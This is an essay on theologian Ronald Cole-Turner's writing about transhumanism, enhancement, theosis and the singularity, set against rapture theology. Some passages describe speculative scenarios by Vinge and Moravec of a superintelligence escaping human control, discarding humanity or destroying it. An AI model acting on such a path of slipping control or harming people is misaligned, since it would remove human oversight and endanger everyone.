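# Ronald Cole-Turner on transhumanism, human enhancement and superintelligence

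## "Transhumanism and Transcendence" (2011) and its background

Ronald Cole-Turner (born 1948) is a Protestant theologian who writes about genetics, human enhancement and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death, through technology. He holds that Christians share the transhumanists' hope of going beyond what human beings now are, but look to God rather than technology for the change. His main early statement of this position is *Transhumanism and Transcendence*, a 2011 essay collection that he edited. He later wrote about superintelligence, human perfection and the technological singularity, a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technology advance too fast to foresee or control.

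### Career and work on genetics

Cole-Turner studied literature at Wheaton College, earned a doctorate in systematic theology at Princeton Theological Seminary and became a minister of the United Church of Christ. In 1996 he joined Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, a Presbyterian school, where he taught for 25 years and is now H. Parker Sharp Professor Emeritus of Theology and Ethics. According to the seminary's farewell profile, he focused on genetics, biotechnology and cloning for his first ten years there, then turned to enhancement and transhumanism around 2006.

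The main product of the genetic work was *Design and Destiny* (Cole-Turner, 2008), a collection of Jewish and Christian essays on germline modification, meaning genetic changes to eggs, sperm or early embryos that later generations inherit. Secular critics such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama had expected religious support in opposing the technique, but Cole-Turner reported that all but one of the seven contributed chapters found no religious reason to rule it out in principle. The approval required the technique to be acceptably safe, spare embryos, avoid deepening injustice and serve only therapy.

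### Therapy, enhancement, grace and eschatology

Therapy restores a human capacity to its normal level, and enhancement raises it above that level. Giving a hormone to bring a child with a growth disorder up to ordinary height is therapy, while giving it to a child of ordinary height is enhancement. Writers on the subject still use this distinction to organise their material. For example, a 2025 discussion paper on transhumanism from the Christian organisation ISCAST has separate sections for "restorative" and "enhancement" technologies.

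Cole-Turner doubts that the distinction between therapy and enhancement can separate morally acceptable uses of a technique from unacceptable ones. In 2008 he argued that secular bioethics rests on individual autonomy, which makes it hard to explain why parents may use a technique to avoid a disease but not to choose a trait. He also objected to drawing the line at what is statistically normal, because treatment moves the norm and so creates new patients in the next generation. For example, three adults who are 150, 170 and 190 centimetres tall have an average height of 170. If doctors bring the shortest up to 170, the average rises to about 177, and two of the three are now below it.

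Instead of drawing a line, Cole-Turner wanted theologians to offer a vision of what human beings are for. He drew on the Jesuit ethicist James Keenan, who saw no problem in pursuing perfection itself, only difficulty in deciding which perfection to pursue. A technique that enhances a trait might be used for domination or generosity, and Cole-Turner thought the moral difference lay in the user's intention. He conceded a drawback: lawmakers cannot see intentions, so this view gives them little to write into law. He nevertheless kept to it, and was still explaining why such a line fails to settle moral questions in a podcast interview, *Ron Cole-Turner & The Theology of Transformation* (Redding and Cole-Turner, 2017).

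Cole-Turner's argument about transhumanism also uses the terms grace and eschatology. In Christian theology, grace is God's undeserved goodness, which gives life and wholeness to creation. Eschatology is religious teaching about the final future of human beings and the universe, a state theologians call the eschaton. Christian eschatology includes resurrection. Several of the theologians in the 2011 volume treat the transhumanist hope for an ageless body or an uploaded mind as an eschatology too, so they think it can compete with the Christian one.

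### The volume and its contributors

*Transhumanism and Transcendence* has thirteen chapters. Cole-Turner wrote the first, to frame the argument, and the last, to sum up the findings. In a blog post announcing the book, *New Book on "Transhumanism and Transcendence"* (2011), he said the eleven other authors all criticise transhumanism and think it poses a real challenge to Christian theology. Some were established scholars and others were still finishing doctorates on the subject.

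Two chapters concern possible Christian forerunners of transhumanism. Michael Burdett discusses Francis Bacon, who hoped that science would repair some effects of the Fall; Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian thinker who wanted to use technology to raise the dead; and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit who believed that evolution was moving toward a cosmic Christ. David Grumett writes only about Teilhard. Other authors write on cyborgs, gender, animals, and the relation between life extension and theosis, the teaching that human beings are to share in God's life. The disagreement that matters most for Cole-Turner's own position appears in five of the remaining chapters.

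Karen Lebacqz is the most open to enhancement. *Between Bioconservatism and transhumanism* (Bardziński, 2015) quotes her describing Christian theology as a story of Creation, Fall and Redemption. Creation and Fall suggest limits on human striving, but in her view Redemption "trumps" them and leaves some room for enhancement. She points out that Jesus raised Lazarus from the dead and that the Book of Revelation promises a world without pain or dying. She concludes that there is reason to embrace enhancements that take away pain, death and limits on human life.

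Kyle Hubbard, reviewing the book in *Christian Scholar's Review*, objects that a miracle of Christ, or a promise about the end of time, does not show that people may pursue the same result now with technology. Each enhancement would need its own ethical argument, and he finds none in the chapter. The objection is sound, because a promise that God will one day abolish death has no bearing on the price, risks or fairness of a particular drug. Lebacqz's evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a Christian who expects a world without death cannot easily claim that mortality is a good in itself which technology must leave alone.

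Ted Peters likes the transhumanists' creativity and their wish to change things, which he regards as gifts from God. But he thinks they lack any sense of how deep sin goes, by which he means the lasting human capacity to corrupt whatever people achieve. He notes that biologists such as Ernst Mayr and Stephen Jay Gould deny that evolution has progress built into it. He also holds that because human beings are free, every gain in power is also a gain in the power to do evil. Bardziński reads Peters as accepting some improvements, such as a longer and healthier life, but wanting severe limits on others. His view has barely changed since. Peters (2020) called himself a "transhumanist sympathizer" who feared that sin might turn technology to destruction before any utopia arrived, and Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, again asked for realism about original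 sin.

Michael Spezio, a theologian who also does research in neuroscience, examines a proposal by some transhumanists to suppress painful emotions such as grief, guilt and anxiety, for example to protect soldiers from post-traumatic stress. He replies that a soldier without these emotions would probably be unable to respond properly to a wounded comrade or cope with civilian life afterwards. The proposal would therefore defeat the transhumanists' stated aim of making people more loving and more rational. Spezio takes his view of human beings as creatures of relationship from the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer. But in his later work Bonhoeffer also welcomed scientific progress and complained that Christians dwelt too much on human weakness, which gives Spezio grounds for cautiously supporting some enhancements. Hubbard thinks the chapter is one of the best in the book. Its strength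 is that a reader can accept the argument about soldiers without accepting any theology.

Gerald McKenny places Christianity between the transhumanists and a group he calls humanistic naturalists, who find the goods of human life in human vulnerability. These naturalists argue, for example, that someone who could not suffer could hardly sympathise. According to McKenny, both camps assume that anyone who gains goods beyond natural human capacities must give up those capacities and so cease to be human, a loss that transhumanists accept and naturalists refuse. McKenny rejects this assumption. He argues that a person in communion with God enjoys a good that far exceeds natural human capacities, but that grace works by extending those capacities, so the person "remains human".

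McKenny gives the volume's most exact account of how a Christian can want to go beyond human limits and still reject the transhumanist route. But anyone who does not believe in communion with God has no reason to accept his counterexample. The argument also shows only that a memory drug or a longer life is different from what Christians hope for, not that either would be wrong.

Brent Waters is the least friendly to transhumanism. He treats it as a rival religion with its own scheme of salvation, in which people rescue themselves from a defective body and no longer need a hope beyond this life. His example is the philosopher Max More, who believes that individuals can refashion themselves into whatever they want to be. More presents this as a conclusion of reason, but Waters thinks that More's idea of a self free of every tie it has not chosen comes from one particular political tradition,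 and that his posthuman is "little more than a hyperlibertarian". Waters also compares the movement with two teachings that the early church condemned: the Manichean belief that matter is evil and the soul must escape it, and the Pelagian belief that human beings can perfect themselves by their own efforts.

The Manichean comparison fits some transhumanists better than others. Farman's encyclopedia article *Transhumanism* (2022) identifies the movement's core argument as the claim that the mind is reducible to something more basic than its biology. Waters's charge has force against someone who holds that view and hopes to leave the body behind. It has much less force against someone who wants the body to stay healthy for 150 years, although the Pelagian comparison applies to both.

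### Cole-Turner's own chapters

Cole-Turner begins the closing chapter by reporting that he and his contributors all accept evolution, and therefore reject the belief that human nature is "fixed and final" and that any attempt to change it must be impossible or immoral. This means he has to base any objection to transhumanism on something other than the simplest religious argument, that God made human beings as they are and nobody may alter the design.

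In the introduction, Cole-Turner writes that transhumanism forces "uncomfortable questions about our deepest desires", a line Hubbard quotes from page 14, as well as about the means of satisfying them and where technological change will lead. His 2011 blog post applies these questions to research on ageing. Christians promise a form of life beyond the present one, while researchers treat ageing as a problem and try to slow or reverse it. An onlooker may conclude that "religion promises but technology delivers" and ask what religion is still for. Cole-Turner calls the research's success debatable but sets that point aside, because he is concerned with where people place their hopes and what form of life they hope for. He says that he neither rejects nor fears technology, but he worries that people may settle for too little.

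The argument therefore rests on a judgement about what a good life is, not on technical forecasts, and Cole-Turner draws that judgement from Christian teaching. A breakthrough in the biology of ageing would not undermine the argument, but this also means that no experiment could refute it.

Miller (2022), a hostile critic, reports in *Can Christian Ethics Save Transhumanism?* that Cole-Turner links therapy with redemption and enhancement with glorification in *Transhumanism and Transcendence*. In Christian doctrine, redemption repairs what sin has damaged, and glorification raises the redeemed to a higher state than the one they lost. The parallel explains why Cole-Turner takes enhancement seriously as a theological subject, since Christians also expect more than repair. Miller also says that the glorified self in this account is "disembodied". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the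 volume, in which many authors criticize transhumanists for undervaluing the body.

The other teaching is a paradox from the Gospels. Cole-Turner writes on page 198 that at the heart of Christianity is the belief that "by losing our lives, we gain true life". This bears on all three questions in the introduction. Transhumanists want to keep and enlarge the lives they have, use technology to do so, and end up with more life if all goes well. A Christian who believes the paradox thinks that a person can succeed at every step and still not gain true life.

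Hubbard takes the paradox to mean that Christians should make submission to death the focus of life, which goes further than the words he quotes. Cole-Turner had opened the last chapter of *Design and Destiny* by describing how strong the religious commitment to healing is. The paradox concerns what a person lives for, and nothing in it forbids a patient to accept treatment or even thirty extra years of life. A transhumanist might well answer that a person could give those extra years to others, and the paradox alone does not rule that answer out.

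### Reviews

Hubbard finds that many of the contributors criticize transhumanists for neglecting the good of the body, expecting engineering to bring about a final state that Christians await from God, and making victory over natural limits the goal of life. He illustrates the first criticism from Waters and the second from a page of Peters's chapter. He thinks the third is the most important, and quotes Cole-Turner, the editor, on it. On this reading, Cole-Turner's own contribution concerns the goal of life more than objections to particular technologies.

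Two of Hubbard's complaints about the book apply directly to Cole-Turner. Hubbard thinks the introduction explains transhumanism in too little detail, and he advises readers to start with a set of frequently asked questions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist. He also thinks the introduction fails to persuade a Christian that a movement with a few thousand adherents deserves her attention. This second complaint is now weaker, because Cole-Turner's challenge concerns a hope that people may place in technology whether or not they join a movement.

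Hubbard also regrets the near absence of recent Catholic theology, although three popes had written at length on technology. As editor, Cole-Turner is responsible for this omission, but it doesn't affect his own argument. The omission is odd because his *Design and Destiny* had a chapter on official Catholic teaching about genetics, and he quoted John Paul II there. Hubbard's remaining complaints concern only the contributors. He criticizes the weak inference in Lebacqz and doubts that Burdett has found a Christian tradition of support for enhancement, since Bacon, Fedorov and Teilhard were unconnected outliers.

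Filip Bardziński, a Polish philosopher, reads the book as a search for a third way between transhumanists such as Bostrom and "bioconservatives" such as Fukuyama and Kass, who want to protect human nature from alteration. The description suits Cole-Turner, who accepts that human nature can change but asks what the change is for. Bardziński is less reliable when he calls the volume a collection of voices "in favor of human enhancement and transhumanism". His own chapter summaries count against this, especially his summary of Waters's chapter, and both Hubbard and Cole-Turner describe the contributors as critics. He is more reliable when he concludes that the contributors disagree about how far human beings can transcend themselves and that the question needs more work.

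Carr (2015), in *A Review of Ronald Cole-Turner. Transhumanism and Transcendence*, writes from a conservative evangelical position. He praises the authors for learning their opponents' views before answering them, and singles out Spezio's argument about soldiers. He objects to their theology, which he calls inconsistent because one passage appeals to the creation of human beings in God's image while another has redemption override creation. But the passage on redemption is by Lebacqz, and the one on God's image is in another author's chapter, more than a hundred pages later. An editor of such a collection would expect its theologians to disagree. Carr's other main objection is that belief in evolution keeps the authors from reading Genesis as directly relevant. This does apply to Cole-Turner, who states that belief on behalf of them all. Whether it counts against him depends on how one reads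 Genesis, and Carr assumes a conservative reading without arguing for it.

Miller extends the same point to ethics. He argues that if human nature has no fixed definition, nobody can say who has human rights, and the transhumanist may sacrifice present people to future ones. He repeats the charge at greater length in *Christian Transhumanism and the Loss of Human Personhood* (Miller, 2024), where he labels the contributors Christian transhumanists and says Cole-Turner teaches salvation by technology. The label ignores the criticisms that all of them make. The question about rights is fair, and a 2008 chapter by Cole-Turner offers material for a reply. He wrote there that the meaning of human nature comes from the relation of human beings to other creatures and ultimately to God, and cannot be determined from their biology. He also called for the unconditional inclusion of all human lives,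 technologically modified or not. On that view, people keep their rights if their genomes are altered. The view does not settle how much a creature could change before it stopped being human, and a reader who does not believe in God would need another foundation for the rights.

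## Superintelligence, the singularity and the rapture, from 2012

The 2011 volume dealt mostly with changes that people might make to themselves. Cole-Turner then wrote about machines that might surpass people in *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012), an article for the journal *Zygon*. He compares the idea of a technological singularity with popular American evangelical beliefs about the end of the world, including the rapture, in which Christ lifts living believers off the earth. The article is his main discussion of superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level. He describes and compares beliefs in it but does not forecast a singularity or propose any policy on AI.

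### The history of the singularity idea

Physicists use "singularity" for a place, such as the centre of a black hole, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite and the laws of physics no longer apply. Cole-Turner thinks this may have suggested the technological meaning, because the ordinary "laws" of technological progress would break down in a similar way.

He traces the idea to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, who both worked on the Manhattan Project. Ulam recalled in 1958 that they had discussed how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam was describing technology in general and did not single out intelligent machines.

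The computer scientist Irving John Good described the mechanism in a 1962 talk. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and the result an "intelligence explosion".

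Good's argument for an explosion also needs the premise that each improvement makes the next one quicker to find, which Cole-Turner does not examine. Suppose the first redesign takes two years. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into four years. But if each takes twice as long as the one before, the first ten will take more than 2,000 years, even though each machine is still better than the last.

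In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and by 2030 at the latest. He expected progress after that to move beyond any hope of control, "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the singularity part of a history of the universe. According to his "law of accelerating returns", evolution speeds up in both living things and technology because each stage produces better methods for creating the next. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. Cole-Turner places the singularity at the end of the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence reorganises matter and energy to compute as well as possible, first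 in one region and eventually everywhere. Kurzweil estimates that such a universe could perform 10^90 calculations per second. Because even this number is finite, he also imagines intelligence creating and colonising other universes.

People therefore mean different things by the singularity. Cole-Turner cites a survey by Anders Sandberg, who found three main elements in accounts of it: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Transhumanists also disagree about how likely any of this is, although almost all who expect a singularity expect it this century. Good's argument is only about the design of machines, and most of the material that invites comparison with the end of the world comes from Kurzweil.

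### Lindsey, Warren and Bell

Cole-Turner represents the religious side with three American authors whose combined sales may exceed 100 million copies. He gives the most space to Hal Lindsey, who wrote *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) with Carole C. Carlson. Lindsey reads the Bible as a detailed forecast. He argues that its prophecies about Jesus came true, so readers should trust the rest.

Lindsey's schedule depends on a saying of Jesus that "this generation" would not pass away until the predicted events had happened. He takes this to mean the generation that saw the rebirth of Israel in 1948. He counts a generation as about forty years, which puts the events at around 1988.

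The rapture comes first, almost without warning. Believers rise to meet Christ in the air and receive bodies that do not age, hurt or decay. A seven-year "Tribulation" follows on earth. The Antichrist rules and at first brings peace and prosperity, but halfway through he declares himself God and all-out war breaks out. Lindsey expects this war to be nuclear. Christ then returns, destroys his enemies and reigns for a thousand years of peace, during which even the animals stop eating one another. Some people rebel at the end. Christ judges them, takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and earth. Tim LaHaye and Jerry Jenkins later turned this scheme into the *Left Behind* novels, which sold millions of copies.

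Rick Warren, who wrote *The Purpose Driven Life*, thinks speculating about the date of Christ's return is futile. He describes life on earth as preparation for eternity, in which God gradually improves a person's character. Cole-Turner sees a similarity to Bostrom's description of human nature as a "work-in-progress", but Warren means a moral change and warns that the wish to become a god is Satan's oldest temptation. Rob Bell, who wrote *Love Wins* (2011), treats heaven and hell largely as conditions that people create by their choices. He expects God to renew this world and wants people to help.

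Cole-Turner says that all three writers are at odds with most academic theology of the past hundred years. He chose them because they show what many Americans believe, so a similarity between Lindsey and Kurzweil does not mean that Cole-Turner's own views resemble Kurzweil's.

### How the future will differ, and what will cause the change

Cole-Turner compares the writers on three questions, beginning with how the future will differ from the present. History might continue, perhaps at a faster pace. People might move somewhere else, by space travel or by rapture, while remaining much as they are. Or the universe might become something different. Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect this last kind of change, down to the universe's basic physical order. Lindsey says little about how this would work physically, while Kurzweil describes it as matter becoming intelligent.

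The rapture is a poor example of moving without changing. Cole-Turner himself quotes Lindsey's statement that believers will be "changed in essence", and Lindsey promises them new bodies. Lindsey is therefore closer to transhumanism than the classification suggests, because many transhumanists also hope for a body that does not age.

Lindsey attributes the change to a conflict between God and Satan. Each person can accept or refuse Jesus, but nobody can alter the outcome. He thinks technology mostly makes matters worse by magnifying the effects of human brokenness. Warren and Bell think technology does much good, but they do not believe it can save anyone. Kurzweil considers it decisive because it produces the singularity.

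Cole-Turner sees this human role as the main difference between Kurzweil and the religious writers, but says the difference "is not absolute and should not be overstated". In Kurzweil's account, people start the process, but superhuman intelligence soon takes over and makes the larger changes. Both sides therefore expect a power greater than humanity to transform the world. The religious writers believe this power existed from the beginning, while Kurzweil's godlike intelligence emerges through the process itself. This idea reminds Cole-Turner of Alfred North Whitehead and Charles Hartshorne, philosophers who held that God develops along with the world.

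This is a fair description of the later stages, but the difference is large at the start. Nobody can prevent the rapture Lindsey predicts, whereas the process Good describes begins only when somebody builds the first ultraintelligent machine, which people could decide not to do. Kurzweil leaves less room for that decision, because he thinks acceleration is rooted in the nature of evolution. Cole-Turner also understates the human role in Bell. Near the end of the article, he says that for Warren and Bell human choices settle only personal destinies, but earlier he says that Bell sees human beings as God's partners "in taking the world somewhere".

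### Stages known in advance

Finally, Cole-Turner asks whether the change will come in distinct stages that people can know in advance. He finds that Kurzweil and Lindsey both think it will, and that both expect it within a generation. The table lists each man's stages in order.

| Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Israel's rebirth and political crises in the Middle East | Rapid advances in supercomputing and AI |
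| Rapture of believers | Uploading of human minds, so that people can "live" indefinitely |
| Seven years of Tribulation | Singularity, with almost instantaneous progress |
| Christ's return and the judgement of the dead | Saturation of matter by intelligence in one region |
| A thousand years of peace, then a revolt | Possible departure of that intelligence to a new universe |
| A new heaven and earth | Saturation of the whole universe, then the creation of others |

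Cole-Turner sees an odd resemblance between the rapture and the possible departure to a new universe, an idea Kurzweil takes from the futurist John Smart. But the two events come at different points in their sequences, and the rapture takes individual believers, whereas the intelligence of a whole region would leave for the new universe. Kurzweil's sequence also has no Antichrist, no final battle and no judgement that separates the saved from the lost. Cole-Turner calls the similarities "surprisingly strong", which is true of the general pattern of one transformation after another but less true of what happens at each stage.

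Kurzweil claims to know the stages in advance, but not everyone who expects a singularity does. For Vinge, the singularity is the point where old models of the future stop working, so someone who takes this view seriously cannot also say what will happen to the universe next.

### Dated predictions and the likeness to religion

Lindsey's forty years ended in 1988 without a rapture. Cole-Turner says that after such a failure, people lose confidence in the specific prediction but may keep the wider faith and revise the schedule. The first Christians expected the resurrection of all the dead within a few decades of the resurrection of Jesus, and later generations changed their beliefs when it did not come. He sees the move from Lindsey's timetable to the more flexible views of Warren and Bell as a similar adjustment. He asks whether Kurzweil faces the same test, and says that it "remains to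 be seen" whether the singularity will arrive or its supporters will modify their vision.

The test will soon apply to several forecasts. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 and his outer limit is 2030, while Kurzweil's book gives 2045. A missed date would count against the method that produced it, but it would not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Lindsey's failure is even weaker evidence about AI, because he took his date from scripture rather than from trends in computing, as Kurzweil did. The test does give a good reason to distrust anyone who moves the date after every failure and never names a result that would change the forecast.

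People can also check forecasts of an intelligence explosion before the predicted date by seeing whether AI systems help design their successors and whether this speeds up progress. The transhumanist FAQ that Cole-Turner quotes calls this process a "positive feedback loop". If AI systems did much of the design work and progress did not speed up, that would be evidence against an explosion at any date.

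Other scholars have made more of the likeness to religion. Cole-Turner quotes Robert Geraci, who argues that "Apocalyptic AI" takes its worldview directly from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, including the hope of a transcendent new world and purified bodies. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, published in the same issue of *Zygon*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) argues that transhumanism gives technology a religious significance. She finds the religious themes in the part of the movement that hopes for immortality in machines, and considers the part that works on present-day enhancement straightforwardly secular. Such language has since spread well beyond transhumanism. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) describes "a theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley, where some people hope that AI will overcome death and others fear that it will end civilisation.

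Cole-Turner offers two possible explanations of the likeness without choosing between them. Centuries of religion may have produced a culture that is always discontented and expecting a different future. Or the advocates of technological change may be inventing a new religion, with a god who arrives only at the end.

Either explanation might account for the singularity's appeal, but only evidence about machines can show whether a machine can design a better one. A forecast can resemble an old hope and still be right. However, if people believe in the singularity partly because it satisfies a religious longing, their number and enthusiasm are weak evidence that it will happen. The same caution applies to predictions of catastrophe, since apocalyptic writing contains as much destruction as hope.

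### Danger, control and later statements

Cole-Turner says that people can easily ignore the question of whether to love or fear a singularity. He credits Vinge as the first to see the danger, and as one of only a few who do. Vinge had complained that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge did not expect such a machine to serve people as a "tool", since people do not serve less intelligent animals such as rabbits in that way. The credit is a little too generous, because Good's sentence about the last invention, in the published version of his talk, includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Cole-Turner's quotation leaves out.

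His own remarks on the danger are mostly questions. He asks whether people can make themselves fully transhuman or must first create a superhuman intelligence to do it, and whether anyone would still need humans, or even transhumans, once that intelligence existed. After describing Kurzweil's universe full of "our intelligence", he asks whether it would still be ours, or whether human beings would only have been its "launch vehicle, no longer needed or wanted".

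These questions point to a gap in Kurzweil's account. He promises that people will gain power over their fates, but a superintelligence that takes over invention might also take that power away. Tirosh-Samuelson summarises a similar, earlier scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which machines first look after human needs, then lose interest in humanity and spread through the universe. A superintelligence that no longer needs people might leave them alone, support them or destroy them. Cole-Turner does not say which he thinks most likely or how anyone could keep control.

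Cole-Turner considers Vinge, whose superhuman intelligence may or may not be benevolent, the most obvious secular counterpart to Lindsey, though he thinks science fiction about warring superhuman civilisations comes even closer. He puts Kurzweil nearer to Warren and Bell, because Kurzweil has "remarkable confidence" that the evolution of intelligence is good. According to the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) in Berkeley, Kurzweil was later one of about 350 people in technology who signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ted Peters, who also wrote for the 2011 volume, is more direct than Cole-Turner. In Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), he names "the danger of Superintelligence rendering the human race extinct" as one of two dangers that cause public anguish.

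Cole-Turner discussed related ideas in later years. In the abstract of his article *Eschatology and the Technologies of Human Enhancement* (2016), he mentions technology that could enhance intelligence or even create a new human species, and asks theologians to take such changes into account when they write about the end of history. In their 2017 podcast, Redding and Cole-Turner discussed a universe that becomes "luminous" or intelligent. They also asked whether people could engineer anything outside the scope of the incarnation, the Christian teaching that God became human in Christ. The episode's published notes do not apply that question to AI.

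A search for later statements by Cole-Turner about AI or superintelligence, focused on 2023 to 2026, found none, though he may have made some. His publications in those years include *Soul-altering substances* (Cole-Turner, 2023), *Psychedelic Mysticism and Christian Spirituality* (Cole-Turner, 2024) and the book *Psychedelics and Christian Faith* (Cole-Turner, 2025), all about psychedelic drugs and religious experience. He had already written about this subject in *Psychedelic Mystical Experience* (Cole-Turner, 2022), his contribution to *Ethics, Religion, and Spiritual Health*, a collection on AI and other enhancement technologies. The next article in the original journal issue, by another author, was about whether superintelligence will lead to spiritual enhancement.

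## Grace, technology and self-giving, 2015 to 2018

After comparing other people's expectations of the future in 2012, Cole-Turner spent the next few years writing about his own views on what transformation Christians should hope for and whether technology can have any part in it. In 2015 he said that God works through technology. By 2018 he thought that using enhancement technology mattered little to a Christian life.

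### Grace as the cause of the change

In *Going beyond the human*, in *Theology and Science*, Cole-Turner (2015) argues that transhumanists ask good questions about the human future, but that Christian theology cannot accept their movement in its usual form. He objects that transhumanists expect technology to carry people beyond their present limits, while Christians expect grace to do it. He still thinks technology can contribute to the future that God intends for creation. In his view, God works through technology and people may contribute by using it, but "it is always God's doing".

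*Technology and Eschatology*, a Metanexus essay comparing Christian and transhumanist hopes, argues that an event can have an ordinary human cause and still be God's work, and it applies this reasoning to technology. The idea sounds contradictory if God and human beings divide the work between them, but someone who thanks God for bread does not deny that a farmer grew the wheat.

On this view, a Christian and a transhumanist could agree on every medical fact about a drug that adds twenty years to people's lives. They would still disagree about whom to thank for it, and perhaps about whether a longer life was what people most needed. The appeal to grace therefore gives a laboratory little guidance about what to build. Cole-Turner also needs a way to tell which uses of technology contribute to what God is doing, because people use it to torture and kill, and few Christians would call that God's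 work. His later papers on self-giving partly answer this question.

### Theosis

Cole-Turner (2015) writes that "Transhumanism is a Christian concept" in a second article titled *Going beyond the Human*, published in the theology journal *Dialog*. He argues that today's transhumanists secularised the Christian promise of theosis by adding evolution and technological progress. He wants Christians to reclaim the idea critically and give it a place in sanctification, the process by which God makes people holy.

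A saying of the fourth-century bishop Athanasius sums up theosis: "God became human so that humanity might become divine." Theologians, especially in the Eastern churches, conclude that the incarnation changed what human nature can become, and that people joined to Christ come to share in God's life without becoming additional gods. The Romanian theologian Dumitru Staniloae, whom Metanexus quotes, describes the greatest possible union with God "without the human being thereby being dissolved into God". A person remains a creature but loses the immorality, ignorance and mortality that separate human beings from God.

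Western theologians have usually described salvation more modestly, as forgiveness followed by moral improvement. Cole-Turner is a Western Protestant, but he finds the Eastern account attractive. In their podcast, Redding and Cole-Turner discussed why theology has to offer more than justification (God's acceptance of the guilty). They also considered the view that the basic human problem is mortality rather than guilt. The appeal of the Eastern account explains much of his sympathy for transhumanists, who also regard death as a problem and hope for a change in human nature.

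Christians disagree about how far the resemblance goes. The Metanexus essay quotes the Orthodox theologian David B. Hart, who sees an "irreconcilable hostility" between the two hopes. Hart argues that the glory theosis promises is already hidden in every person, including those whom others dismiss as defective, and is not reserved for an improved future race. The Mormon Transhumanist Association lists scientific knowledge and technological power among the means God has ordained to exalt human beings. Cole-Turner stands between them, giving technology a role but crediting God.

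Hart's point implies a large practical difference between transhumanism and theosis. Technology that abolished ageing in 2100 would come too late for everyone who had already died, and might cost too much for many of the living. Theosis is supposed to be open to all of them. A description of transhumanism as a secular version of theosis should therefore mention that it excludes most of the people who have ever lived.

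### The history of the word "transhumanism"

In *Christian Transhumanism*, Cole-Turner (2017) also appeals to the history of the word *transhumanism*, which he traces to the *Paradiso*, the last part of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, from around 1320. Dante's word was a verb he invented, *trasumanar*, which means to pass beyond the human. In the first canto, as he rises towards heaven, he writes that words cannot express this change and compares himself with Glaucus, a fisherman in Greek myth who tasted a herb and became a sea god.

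Dante's herb that makes a man immortal sounds rather like a transhumanist's pill, but he offers it as an example that must suffice for those to whom grace will one day give the experience. *Dante Against the "Transhumanists"* (Darlington-Bell, 2025) also concludes that Dante's transcendence depends on divine grace, and contrasts it directly with the technological transcendence that modern transhumanists want.

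The noun "transhumanism" appeared in the twentieth century, with both secular and religious meanings. Dard and Moatti (2016) report in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'* that the French engineer Jean Coutrot used *transhumanisme* in a 1939 lecture. He gave it several meanings, including a humanism that would keep changing as human beings evolved. In 1940 the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote about "transhumanism" in St Paul, by which he meant the human capacity to go beyond the human condition and meet God.

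The biologist Julian Huxley adopted the word "transhumanism" in 1951. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) quotes a private note of 11 February in which he asked, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He named T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* as his source. In the play, a character uses "transhumanised" to describe a spiritual journey through suffering. Huxley used the word in public lectures in Washington that April and brought it to a wider audience in a 1957 essay. Dunér says that Cole-Turner and several other scholars had wrongly given 1957 as the year of its invention. Some historians have suggested that Huxley found the word in Lighthall, but Dunér notes that they have no precise evidence for this. Eliot was a Christian and a devoted reader of Dante, so the word probably reached Huxley from a Christian source.

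Even so, a word's origin shows little about the people who use it now. An atheist who says "goodbye" is not praying, though the word comes from "God be with you". Huxley had developed most of his ideas from evolutionary biology long before 1951. He had called them "scientific humanism" and then "evolutionary humanism", and he wanted a better label. He also expected the truth of his transhumanism to supersede Christian theology in the long run, which makes it hard to call transhumanism a Christian concept.

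Cole-Turner's claim that transhumanists secularised theosis is about ideas, so it could be true whatever the history of the word. Some evidence supports it. Huxley called his system a religion and wanted it to absorb ideas from the mystics. He was also a friend of the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin and wrote the introduction to the English translation of Teilhard's main book. Dard and Moatti find that religious and scientific versions of transhumanism coexisted comfortably until the 1960s.

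This shows that the two hopes mixed, but not that one came from the other. People wanted to escape death long before Christianity, as Dante's example from Greek myth illustrates. The history better supports the narrower claim that a Christian critic cannot object to transhumanism simply for wanting to go beyond the human, since Christians were writing about doing so six centuries before Huxley.

### Christian transhumanism

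In the 2017 chapter, Cole-Turner argues that human enhancement is so central to Christianity that it justifies the label "Christian transhumanism". He finds three themes in it: moral and mental enhancement, individual immortality and the transformation of the cosmos. He compares each with a secular counterpart, such as Kurzweil's hope for a universe full of intelligence. Redding and Cole-Turner support the cosmic theme with the Letter to the Ephesians, which says God plans to unite all things in Christ. They take this to mean that matter will come to participate in life.

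The podcast page also quotes Cole-Turner himself on the parallel that Miller had found in the 2011 volume, which pairs redemption with therapy and glorification with enhancement. Cole-Turner thinks the theological distinction is similar to the bioethical one and that the two may be historically connected.

He adds that the "normal" state which redemption and therapy aim to restore may never have existed. Because he accepts evolution, he cannot point to a time when human beings were perfect. That state can still be a goal, just as a doctor can aim for normal blood pressure even though nobody has ever had a body that was normal in every respect.

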